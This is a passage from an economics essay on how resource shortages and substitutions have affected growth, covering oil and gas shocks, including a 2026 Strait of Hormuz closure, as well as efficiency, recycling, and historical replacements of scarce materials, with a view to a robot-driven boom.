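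Baqaee and Farhi use the oil disruptions of the 1970s as an example, treating them as a single 13% cut in supply. Oil's share of world spending rose from 1.8% in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. The simple rule, which uses the 1972 share, gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the two shares gives a loss of 0.61%, nearly three times as large but still modest.

Hamilton's estimates for the United States are much larger. All but one of the American recessions between the Second World War and the early 1980s followed a sharp rise in the price of oil. In data up to 1980, GDP was about 1.4% lower than otherwise a year after a 10% rise. Oil made up only a few percent of spending, so the cost of the fuel itself can't account for a drop that large. Hamilton argues that people worried about petrol prices put off buying cars, and carmakers laid off workers who could not quickly find other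 jobs. If so, most of the output was lost because factories stood idle, which the calculations in the table rule out by assumption.

Other economists think Hamilton blames oil for what central banks did. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson argued in 1997 that much of the damage came from the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in response to higher oil prices. Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian went further in *Do We Really Know That Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (2001), arguing that loose monetary policy in the early 1970s caused both the inflation and much of the increase in the price of oil. The estimated effect of oil prices also shrinks considerably when economists include data after 1980. A fair guess is that the shortages explain part of the recessions and policy explains much of the rest.

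According to the World Bank, world output rose in every year of the 1970s, though by less than 1% in 1975. Growth was slower in the following decades than before 1973, but expensive oil is unlikely to be the main reason. The price of oil collapsed in 1986, by which time firms and drivers had also learned to use less of it, yet American productivity growth didn't recover for almost another ten years.

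The oil shock of 2007–08 may be more relevant to an industrial boom than the more famous one of 1973, because growing demand outran supply, whereas in 1973 supply fell below what people were already using. Between 2005 and 2007, no war or embargo took a large amount of oil off the market, but world production stopped growing while demand from China kept rising. By July 2008 the price had passed $140 a barrel. In *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* (2009), Hamilton estimated that without the rise in oil prices the United States would probably not have been in recession in the year before the financial collapse of September 2008. That estimate is disputable, since house building was already falling fast.

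### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks, Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues published *What If?* (2022), which estimated what would happen if the imports stopped. They assumed that after finding other suppliers and burning more coal, Germany would still have 30% less gas. Germans spent only about 1% of national income on gas, so the simple rule implies a loss of about 0.3%. Allowing for the difficulty of replacing gas at short notice, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at 0.5% to 3% of GDP.

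Industry leaders and trade unions thought this absurdly low. They feared that if a chemical plant lost its gas, the factories that depended on its products would stop too, and so on through the economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such models. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, estimated that the loss could reach 12% if falling demand made the initial damage worse.

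Russia reduced gas deliveries in June and stopped them almost entirely around the end of August. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, described the outcome in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany bought much more gas from other countries and reduced its consumption by about 20%, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production in energy-intensive industries fell sharply, but total industrial production declined only slightly, and the country had a mild recession over the winter.

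The feared chain reaction did not happen, largely because firms could import the products that had become too expensive to make. Ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser, takes a lot of gas to produce, so German chemical companies made less of it and bought it abroad. Importing made sense for one country, but would have been impossible if the whole world had lost the same share of its gas.

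Critics object that the result was not a fair test. The cut-off came in late summer, after Germany had spent months filling its storage sites, whereas an embargo would have begun in April. The government also committed up to €200 billion to protect households and firms from high prices. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany would probably have managed even if deliveries had stopped in April, because so much gas remained in storage at the end of the winter.

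In *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024), Krebs and Isabella Weber dispute the size of the loss. They compare Germany's output with the growth expected before the crisis and find a loss comparable to those of recent major recessions. The German economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, so a comparison with 2021 alone understates the loss. But a comparison with the earlier trend also includes the effects of everything else that went wrong after 2021, such as higher interest rates and weaker exports to China. The total loss from gas was probably nearer to the forecast of Bachmann and colleagues than to 12%, but the long stagnation makes it hard to say how near.

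### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A much larger test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf, as AP's *IMF Expects World Economy to Grow a Sluggish 3% This Year* (2026) reports. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it, roughly a fifth of world consumption. Gulf producers that could not ship their oil had to cut output, by at least 10 million barrels a day by mid-March, according to Business Today's *From 20 mn barrels a day to a trickle* (2026).

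By June, the International Energy Agency (IEA) had judged that the world had lost more oil and gas than in the crises of 1973, 1979 and 2022 combined, according to Khaleej Times' *Global economy nears ‘red zone’ as Hormuz crisis drains oil buffers* (2026). Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that, by the agency's figures, the Gulf had supplied 2.8 billion fewer barrels of oil and 60 billion fewer cubic metres of gas by November. That much oil would meet world demand for about four weeks.

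The strait never closed completely, and in August 7.6 million barrels a day still passed through it, 13.1 million fewer than before the war. By September, Gulf exports of crude oil by all routes had returned to more than 75% of their pre-war level, according to The National's *IMF official says Iran war price shock buffers are narrowing* (2026). For 2026 as a whole, the IEA expects world oil supply to fall by 4.8 million barrels a day and demand by 2.7 million, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). The fall in supply is about 4.5%.

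Business Today's *IMF flags prolonged economic fallout from Middle East war* (2026) summarises an account by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of how the world coped with the severe oil shortage in the second quarter. Gulf producers sent some oil through other ports. Producers elsewhere added 2 million barrels a day, and stocks supplied another 4 million. Higher prices closed the remaining gap by reducing consumption by about 5 million barrels a day. China, the largest importer, bought 23% less foreign crude oil between March and June than a year earlier.

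World growth slowed only a little. The IMF estimates that the closure would have taken 0.9 percentage points off growth in 2026 if nobody had found other supplies, drawn down stocks or already become less dependent on oil. These adjustments cut the loss to about 0.3 points, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). In October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1%, after 3.5% in 2025. In December the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast from 2.9% to 3.2%, as The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) reports.

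These forecasts also reflect an unrelated boom in AI investment, which raised growth while the war reduced it, so growth of 3% doesn't show that the loss of oil was harmless. The IMF's estimate of 0.3 points is a better measure because it covers the closure alone, but it comes from a model, and the IMF published it before the year was over.

Earlier forecasts were much gloomier. In May the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected world growth to fall from 3% to below 2%, with a shallow recession in the second half of the year, if the strait stayed largely closed until September, according to Financial Express' *Brent may hit $200/bbl if Hormuz closure extends through 2026* (2026). That scenario is fairly close to what happened. If the strait stayed largely closed all year, the consultancy expected world output to shrink by up to 0.4% and oil to approach $200 a barrel. The IMF's October forecast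 puts the average oil price at about $96 in 2026, roughly 41% more than in 2025.

The cost-share rule erred in the opposite direction. At 2025 prices the world spent a little over 2% of its income on oil, and consumption in 2026 will be about 2.6% lower. Even with some allowance for the rise in oil's share and the growth in consumption that would otherwise have occurred, the rule gives a loss of at most about 0.1% of world output. The IMF's figure is around three times as large, but the rule is still useful here because both estimates are small. Some of the difference comes from lost gas, and some presumably from the same knock-on effects that Hamilton found in the 1970s.

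Some economies did far worse than the average. The IMF expects output in 2026 to fall by 16.7% in Kuwait, 16% in Iraq, 15.6% in Qatar and 11.3% in Bahrain. These countries had plenty of oil or gas but could not sell it because their export route was blocked. Saudi Arabia has other export routes, and its output is expected to shrink by only 3.3%, according to The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026). Poor countries that import their energy were short of fuel itself. The IEA's annual report mentions a lack of bottled gas, which many households cook with, according to TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026).

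Stocks made a large difference, but only for a time. IEA members agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, the largest release ever. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026) reports that about 330 million had reached the market by November. World stocks had begun to rise again in October, by 52 million barrels, because Gulf exports recovered faster than demand. If the strait had stayed shut, consumers would have borne more of the adjustment. A stockpile can cover a gap until supply returns, but it does little for an economy whose needs keep growing.

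### How much scarcity slows growth in normal times

A drag on growth is harder to identify than a shock with a clear date, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown with unlimited land and minerals. William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), a reply to an updated version of *The Limits to Growth*. Weighting each resource by its share of income, he estimated that the fixed supply of land and the depletion of fuels and minerals would slow growth by about 0.24 percentage points a year up to 2050, mostly because of energy. Including pollution and climate change raised the estimate to about 0.3.

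A drag of 0.24 percentage points a year leaves output per person in 2050 about 13% lower than it would otherwise be. That is a bigger loss than any of the worldwide shocks since 1973 caused, though hardly anyone would notice the drag in a given year.

In *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* (1999), Martin Weitzman used the market value of minerals in the ground to estimate how much better off the world would be if they could never run out. He estimated that the loss from finite supplies is equivalent to about 1% of each year's consumption. This loss is a one-off reduction in the level of consumption and does not compound, so it is smaller than Nordhaus's figure. The estimate assumes that owners of oil fields and mines have a reasonable idea of future scarcity when they set their prices.

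Ecological economists, who study the economy as a physical system, reject the method behind both estimates. The physicist Reiner Kümmel argues in *The Second Law of Economics* (2011) that energy's share of costs greatly understates its contribution to output. Firms can't freely swap energy for labour, because their machines need a certain amount of power to run, so the price of energy needn't match what it adds to production. Kümmel fitted growth equations that allowed for this and found that a 1% increase in energy raised output by roughly half a percent in several industrial countries, around ten times what the cost share implies. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr reached similar conclusions in *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009), using a measure of the useful physical work that energy does.

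The statistical evidence for such a large effect is not very convincing. Energy use, capital and output rose together for most of the 20th century, so it is difficult to separate energy's contribution to output from capital's. Higher output also raises energy use, because richer people buy more energy. Recent experience suggests a smaller effect. German energy use fell by about 8% in 2023, which on Kümmel's figure should have reduced output by about 4%, but GDP fell by less than 1%. This comparison is rough, because output would otherwise have grown somewhat, and part of the fall in energy use reflects how statisticians count nuclear power, which Germany abandoned that year.

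The ecological economists have a stronger case about large losses. An economy that spends 5% of its income on energy could not lose nearly all of its energy and keep 95% of its output, and Baqaee and Farhi's work explains why in conventional economic terms. A low cost share is a sign that a resource is plentiful today, but it isn't evidence that people could do without it.

Both estimates of the drag also assume ordinary economic growth. In a robot-driven boom, a resource in fixed supply would slow the spread of machines much as land once slowed population growth. Suppose the resource's share of income stays at 10% and everything else, including robots, doubles every year at first. If technique does not improve, the growth rate falls by half after ten doublings of the machines, because each machine then has about a thousandth as much of the resource to work with. If technique improves by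 1% a year, the formula for the organic economy applies again, and growth eventually settles at 1% divided by 10%, or 10% a year.

The economy would still grow very fast, doubling about every seven years. But a resource that slows today's growth by a fraction of a percentage point would have removed most of the boom's growth. Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. Growth would be faster if robots improved technique by much more than 1% a year, as they might, or expanded the supply of the resource. But if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the resource's share will rise as it becomes scarcer, and growth will slow further.

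### Cap, drag or shock?

| Case | Kind of limit | Where | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land before about 1800 | Cap, rising slowly with technique | Worldwide | Output doubled about once in nine centuries |
| Oil, 1973–80 | Shock | Worldwide | 0.6% of world output on Baqaee and Farhi's method, more in the US on Hamilton's |
| Oil, 2005–08 | Shock, from demand outgrowing supply | Worldwide | Disputed; possibly a mild US recession |
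| Cuba's lost imports, early 1990s | Shock | Local | GDP down 35% |
| Russian gas, 2022 | Shock, perhaps with lasting effects | Mostly local | A mild recession, or several percent against the earlier trend |
| Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Shock | Worldwide, but far worse in the Gulf | 0.3 points of world growth |
| Land and minerals in normal times | Drag | Worldwide | About 0.24 points a year, projected to 2050 |

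It is therefore defensible to say that scarce resources have never capped the growth of industrial economies, but false to say that they have never slowed it or caused shocks. Cuba comes closest to an exception to the first claim, because it could not afford other suppliers, but it eventually adapted. None of the industrial-era shocks in the table cut the world's oil supply by as much as a tenth for long, and all of them ended or eased within a few years.

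Nearly all of these cases also began with a fall in supply, and people managed with less until it recovered or they found a substitute. In a boom, supply could rise quickly and still fall further behind demand every month. The oil market of 2005–08 is the only case in the table that began with demand outgrowing supply, and world demand was then growing by just one or two percent a year.

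## Getting more output from each unit of resource

When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, Americans bought smaller cars and manufacturers worked hard to cut their energy bills. According to Macmillan's *Natural Resources and Growth, Revisited*, part of an economics textbook, US oil use grew roughly in step with GDP per person until 1973, then fell substantially while GDP per person kept growing. The savings paused after 1990, when oil was cheap and drivers went back to larger cars.

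Other resources follow much the same sequence. A shortage raises the price, users give up whatever they value least, and research shifts towards saving the expensive input, which economists call directed technical change. This shift matters more for long-run growth than the initial cutbacks, because cutting back mostly means going without, while a better engine gets more work out of the same fuel.

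### How research responds to expensive energy

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, measured this response in the United States. They treated the economy as combining fossil fuel with a bundle of capital and labour, and used prices and quantities since 1949 to work out how efficiently it used each. Their measure of fuel-saving technology is

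**B = (Y / E) × (s / γ)^(−ε / (1 − ε))**

where *Y* is output, *E* is the fuel used, *s* is fuel's share of income, *γ* is a constant and *ε* is the elasticity of substitution between fuel and the capital–labour bundle.

The data imply that *ε* is very low in the short run. Fuel's share of income rose and fell almost exactly with its price, which means firms hardly reduced their use of fuel within a year of a price rise. The working-paper version (2019) estimates the elasticity at 0.05 by one method and 0.005 by another. At values this low, the second term in the formula barely changes, so *B* is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil fuel.

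Fuel-saving technology improved by only 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, then by 2.54% a year up to 2009. As it sped up, technology that saves capital and labour improved more slowly. Hassler and colleagues estimate that giving up 0.1 percentage points of growth in capital- and labour-saving technology adds about 1.4 points to growth in fuel-saving technology. Because research can shift in this way, fuel scarcity in their model slows growth modestly rather than stopping it. They project that fuel's share of income will eventually settle just below 7%, or around 14% on a less favourable reading of the same data, with consumption still growing at about 1.9% a year. If research could not change direction and fuel-saving technology improved too slowly, the share would approach 100% and scarcity could cap growth.

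Because *B* is so close to output per unit of fossil fuel, it also reflects changes that have little to do with better technology. A country that builds nuclear power stations or imports its steel will appear to have become better at saving fuel. Hassler and colleagues found a similar but smaller acceleration after 1973 when they looked at American manufacturing separately. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, found that neither the growth of services nor greater use of renewables could explain the acceleration. Firms may also have saved fuel by buying more equipment, such as insulation and heat exchangers. That would be less helpful in a boom, when equipment is also scarce.

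High prices may explain only part of the improvement in energy-saving technology. Känzig and Williamson estimate that after eight years, energy price shocks account for about a third of the variation in this technology. They attribute most of the rest to breakthroughs unrelated to prices, some of them perhaps encouraged by government programmes such as the Energy Star efficiency label. But their method attributes as much as possible of the variation that other causes don't explain to these breakthroughs, so the estimate for prices could be too low.

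Research also takes time to respond to higher prices. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patents on energy technology. Slightly more than half of this effect came within five years. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in those five years.

Robots could make the response faster and larger. Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed amount of research, so more work on fuel means less on everything else. An economy that can build its researchers would face less of a trade-off. It would still need a very large improvement, because even at the rate achieved after 1973, output per unit of fuel takes about 27 years to double.

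### Decoupling around the world

GDP decouples from a resource when it grows faster than use of that resource. The decoupling is relative if resource use still grows and absolute if it falls, as American oil use did after the price shocks.

The world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026*. Total energy use has still risen by about half, so energy use has decoupled from output only in relative terms. A 30% fall over 25 years averages 1.4% a year. At that rate, output per unit of energy doubles roughly every 50 years.

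Energy use per unit of GDP has fallen at varying rates. It fell by 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2010, according to Tracking SDG7's *Energy Efficiency*, and by about 2% a year in the 2010s, according to Power Technology. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) reports a fall of only about 1% in 2024. Portfolio's *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (2026) reports that the IEA expects a fall of nearly 3% in 2026, with total energy demand flat and GDP up by around 3%.

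That is close to absolute decoupling, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz explains much of it. Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026) describes people in the worst-affected regions travelling less and switching to public transport. Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* also attributes some of the fall to households and firms that had to consume less, with no real gain in efficiency.

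Industry has made less progress than the average. Its energy use per unit of output fell by almost 2% a year in the 2010s but by less than 0.5% a year after 2019, according to Electricity and Control's *Tracking energy efficiency progress globally* (2026). Most of the improvement expected in industry this year will come from energy-intensive sectors shrinking relative to the rest, according to Portfolio. A robot-driven boom would shift output the other way, towards metals and construction.

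The record for materials is worse. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of biomass, fuels, metals and minerals in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. World GDP grew almost fivefold over the same period, so material use per unit of GDP fell by around 30%. Nearly all of that fall came before 2000. Since then, extraction has grown about as fast as GDP measured at market exchange rates, largely because China built cities, railways and factories on an enormous scale. That boom is the closest recent parallel to a robot-driven one.

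According to work cited in *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption*, world energy use rose about in proportion to GDP from 1900 to 1970, and since then has risen in proportion to GDP to the power of two thirds. Each doubling of GDP now goes with about 60% more energy use. If that continued, an economy a thousand times the size of today's would use a hundred times as much energy. A shift towards metals and construction would probably break this pattern.

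### The Jevons paradox

Jevons based his claim that efficiency raises consumption partly on the Scottish iron industry. Ironmakers there cut the coal they burned per tonne of iron by more than two thirds, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold, as lower prices attracted many new buyers.

Economists now measure the rebound effect, which is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out:

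**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

Suppose a new car needs half as much fuel per kilometre, and its owner responds by driving 20% further. Fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%, so the rebound is 20% of the expected saving. In the Jevons paradox, the rebound exceeds 100% and total use goes up.

The rebound is much smaller among drivers in rich countries because people have only so many hours to drive. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender, in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007), estimated it at about 5% in the short run and 22% in the long run for American motorists between 1966 and 2001. But drivers spend their fuel savings on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy services help whole industries expand. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of these wider effects in 2021 and concluded that rebound across the economy may cancel more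 than half of the expected energy savings.

Estimates for the whole economy vary widely. Känzig and Williamson find that after an energy-saving breakthrough, American energy use falls by much more than output rises. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern applied a related statistical method to American data in 2021 and found a rebound of around 100%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though few economists would now put it near zero.

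A large rebound is bad for conserving a resource, but it is much less of a problem for the claim that scarcity won't stop growth, which requires only that output per unit of the resource rises. The rebound in a robot-driven boom would probably be very high, because the machines' owners would use any energy or metal they saved to build more machines. Efficiency would then make the economy larger without making its mines last longer. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) models a slower version of this, in which use of a finite resource keeps rising for a long time even as research makes it possible to use less of it for the same output.

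### The least energy that a material can take

Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make a material, however efficient the process. Iron ore is largely iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron. For aluminium, the minimum is about 29 megajoules per kilogram. Chemists calculate these minimums from the change in Gibbs free energy, which is the least work that can turn one set of substances into another at a fixed temperature and pressure.

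The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Their energy efficiency could therefore at most double, and real plants would fall short of that because a process with no wasted energy would run infinitely slowly. Getting closer to the minimum also tends to require more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. In a boom, that equipment might be more useful elsewhere.

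Aluminium smelting is an example of how efficiency gains shrink over time. Smelters used roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of aluminium around 1900 and use about 14 today. Efficiency has doubled a little less than twice in more than a century, and it can double at most about once more.

For copper, by contrast, the theoretical minimum energy use is below zero, because most copper ore contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Producers still use a great deal of energy, mainly because they must dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Better ways of breaking and sorting rock could therefore save a lot of energy.

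However, a large gap between actual energy use and the theoretical minimum doesn't guarantee progress. Titanium production uses many times the minimum, but companies still rely on the process William Kroll developed around 1940 because every attempt to replace it has failed.

Computing has improved far faster than any of these. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Few other kinds of resource productivity have grown at anything like the speed of a robot-driven boom. Progress has since slowed, and more efficient chips do little to reduce the steel in a factory or the copper in a motor. If an economy needs all of these inputs, the materials with the least room for improvement will limit how much efficiency can contribute to growth.

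The minimum applies to the energy needed per kilogram of material, so engineers can still save energy by using fewer kilograms. Jonathan Cullen, Julian Allwood and Edward Borgstein estimated in *Reducing Energy Demand* (2011) that practical changes to buildings, vehicles and industrial equipment could save 73% of the world's energy use. That saving is very large by the standards of climate policy, but it would provide slightly less than two doublings of output per unit of energy.

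### What better workers could save

A lot of waste persists because avoiding it takes too much skilled labour. Muiris Moynihan and Julian Allwood examined 23 steel-framed buildings in *Utilization of Structural Steel in Buildings* (2014) and found that the average beam carried less than half the load it safely could. Designers often use the same beam throughout a floor because the labour needed to choose the lightest one for each position would cost more than the steel it saved. Robots and AI designers that worked cheaply enough would make the lighter beams worth using.

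About a quarter of the world's liquid steel and two fifths of its liquid aluminium never reaches a finished product because manufacturers trim it off or reject it. Most of this scrap is remelted, so the main loss is energy and furnace capacity. More precise robots could cast parts closer to their final shape. Tighter tolerances would also allow thinner parts, since designers add material partly to cover variation between parts.

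Machines could also adjust equipment continuously, which human operators rarely have time to do. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. Savings at large chemical plants and steelworks would often be smaller, because engineers have already tuned them closely.

These gains are substantial, but an economy can make each of them only once. If robots halved the steel in every structure and eliminated all the losses between furnace and product, each tonne of liquid steel would build about 2.7 times as much. An economy that doubled every year would still be using as much steel as before in less than a year and a half. More research would bring the savings sooner, but it would not lower the physical minimum of resources that each product needs.

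People who expect a boom can reasonably reply that a kilogram of machinery could become much more productive. A robot that works twice as fast, or for twice as many hours, does twice the work with the same metal. No well-defined minimum exists for the mass of machinery a task requires, so there may be more room for improvement here than in smelting or construction. How much room is unclear, because faster machines need stronger parts and bigger motors, and they wear out sooner.

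### Recycling when the economy doubles every year

Cheap robot labour would transform recycling in an economy of constant size. *What Do We Know About Metal Recycling Rates?* (Graedel et al., 2011) found that, of 60 metals studied, recyclers recovered more than half of the metal in discarded products for only 18, and less than 1% for 34. Many of these metals occur in tiny amounts inside complicated products, which people would have to take apart by hand. Careful dismantling would also keep copper wiring out of scrap steel, where copper causes cracks and is very hard to remove after melting. Recycling can also save a lot of energy, since making recycled aluminium takes only about 5% as much energy as making new aluminium.

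In a fast-growing economy, though, the main problem is a lack of old products. If demand grows at a steady rate and every product lasts equally long, then

**share of demand met by scrap = recovery rate ÷ (1 + growth rate)^lifetime**

with the lifetime in years. The table assumes that robots recover 90% of the metal in everything people throw away.

| Growth in demand | Products last 1 year | Products last 5 years | Products last 20 years |
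|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3% a year | 87% | 78% | 50% |
| 30% a year | 69% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Doubling every year | 45% | 3% | 0.0001% |

With five-year products and annual doubling, even perfect recovery would raise the share only from 2.8% to 3.1%.

The boom could begin with metal from scrap, such as old cars and disused cables. But melting down everything people have ever built would provide only enough metal to build it all once more, leaving none for growth.

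### Equipment that does not need to last

Fast growth also makes durability less valuable in equipment. Much of the material in a solar panel protects it from decades of weather. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all machines are less than a year old, so making them last for 25 years brings little benefit. Lighter, shorter-lived designs would allow more machines to be made from the same material.

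But factories have to replace them sooner. The next table shows how many machines an economy must build each year to keep the same number in service, relative to an economy whose machines last 25 years.

| Lifetime of machines | Economy grows 3% a year | Economy doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0 times as many | 1.001 times as many |
| 5 years | 3.8 times | 1.03 times |
| 2 years | 9.1 times | 1.3 times |
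| 1 year | 18 times | 2 times |

At ordinary growth rates, a machine that lasts five years is worth building only if it uses about a quarter as much material as one that lasts 25. If the economy doubles every year, a material saving of more than 3% is enough. At that growth rate, one-year machines would have to use less than half as much material as long-lived ones, unless recyclers recovered most of the material from worn-out machines. With 90% recovery, mines would need to supply only about 10% more metal than for long-lived machines of the same weight, although factories would still have to process twice as much.

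Some machines could not become much lighter this way. A crane needs enough steel to lift its load, and a motor needs the same amount of copper, however long they are used. The savings would be greatest for panels, coatings, casings and similar parts, where much of the material protects against slow wear.

Short-lived equipment would also be a burden once growth slowed. An economy that had stopped growing would need to replace all of its one-year machines each year, but only 4% of its 25-year machines. If a boom ran into a shortage of some material, producers would therefore need to start making durable equipment well before growth stopped, or much of the economy's output would go to replacements.

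## Replacing scarce materials with abundant ones

Using another metal to carry the current can sometimes eliminate the copper in a motor, whereas efficiency can only reduce it. The optimists' case depends heavily on substitutions of this kind, and four well-documented examples give an idea of how long they take.

### Nitrogen from the air

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes warned that a shortage of nitrogen could limit the supply of wheat. He estimated that farmers could add about 100 million acres of wheat to the existing 163 million, enough to feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931. After that, only higher yields would help. Wheat needs nitrogen in a chemical form that plants can absorb, and the only large supply was sodium nitrate from the deserts of northern Chile. Raising the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would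 take an extra 12 million tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile exported. Even by a generous estimate, the deposits could not supply that much for more than four years.

Crookes was calling for research more than predicting famine. Air is mostly nitrogen, and he proposed using electricity to make the nitrogen react with oxygen. He estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls, artificial nitrate would cost £5 a ton, a third less than the price of Chilean nitrate. Norwegian factories later used a similar method, but a cheaper one overtook it.

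In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber offered the German company BASF a way to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. Carl Bosch had the job of making it work in a factory. Haber's most promising catalyst for speeding up the reaction was osmium. According to Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, the world's supply of osmium was only a few kilograms, and BASF bought it. His team then ran about 20,000 tests and found that cheap mixtures based on iron could be used instead. The reactors caused more trouble. Two steel tubes burst after 80 hours because hot hydrogen had removed the carbon that gave the steel its strength. Bosch solved this by adding a thin inner lining and drilling holes in the outer wall so that hydrogen could leak out harmlessly.

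The first ammonia synthesis plant opened in 1913 (BASF, *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*) and was making 40 tons a day a year later (DPMA, the German patent office). By 1918 Germany was producing more than 200,000 tons a year (National Inventors Hall of Fame). The war sped up this growth because Germany needed nitrogen for explosives and could no longer import it from Chile.

Ten years later, Chile supplied less than a quarter of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, according to figures in the Southland Times (1929), but its deposits had not run out. The German statistical tables *Internationale Übersichten* show Chile producing 3.2 million tonnes of nitrate in 1929, more than before the war. Time's *Nitrate Trust* put the remaining reserve at 400 million tonnes, or about 125 years of mining at that rate, and described a new process that could use ore less than half as rich as the old minimum.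 Outside wartime Germany, then, ammonia won out over nitrate because it was cheap, before any nitrate shortage forced the change. This makes the case a less impressive example of escape from resource exhaustion than it usually sounds.

Factories now make about 180 million tonnes of ammonia a year, almost all by the Haber-Bosch process, using about 1% of the world's energy, according to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* estimates that nitrogen fertiliser supports about half of humanity. Crops need nitrogen as much as ever, but chemists replaced a scarce source of it with an abundant one that takes more energy to use.

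### Synthetic rubber

American synthetic rubber production grew much faster. By the spring of 1942 Japan had captured the Southeast Asian plantations that supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber, and the country had less than a year's supply left. American factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 tons in 1944, which exceeded all the rubber the country used in 1940. Output doubled about every six months, faster than the robot stock grows in Davidson and Hadshar's initial estimate.

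Conditions were unusually good. German chemists had worked out the main recipe around 1930, so the Americans only had to build plants. The plants cost the government about $700 million, well under 1% of a year's GDP, and the steel and engineers came from an economy much larger than the rubber industry. Even so, the new industry had to compete for inputs. Refineries were busy making aviation fuel, so much of the early butadiene, the main ingredient, was made from grain alcohol.

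The government also reduced demand for rubber by rationing petrol across the country, mainly to save tyres, and by imposing a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Synthetic rubber overheated in large truck tyres, so they continued to need some natural rubber. Aircraft tyres still need some today.

### Cobalt and the rare earths

In May 1978 rebels invaded the mining region of southern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produced around half of the world's cobalt. The mines soon reopened, but frightened buyers built up stocks, and the average price in 1979 was about four times that of 1977. Loudspeaker makers quickly switched from cobalt magnets to ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic that makes a weaker magnet.

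Motors needed stronger magnets. Researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent ones that used no cobalt (Graedel, Harper and colleagues, 2013, *On the materials basis of modern society*). General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals announced magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron in 1983. By then the price of cobalt had fallen most of the way back to its earlier level.

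Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Magnets that work at high temperatures usually also contain dysprosium, another rare earth. By 2010 China mined more than 95% of the world's rare earths, so manufacturers now depended on China instead of Zaire. That year China cut its export quota by about 40%, and shipments to Japan stopped for roughly two months during a dispute over islands. By the middle of 2011, the price of dysprosium had risen more than tenfold.

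Prices then collapsed. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), the political scientist Eugene Gholz attributes this to new mines outside China, smuggling, and manufacturers using less. Magnet makers learned to put dysprosium only where it was most effective, and in 2016 Honda introduced a hybrid car whose motor contained none. But with rare earths cheap, manufacturers had much less reason to change. The main American producer went bankrupt in 2015, and most carmakers kept using Chinese magnets.

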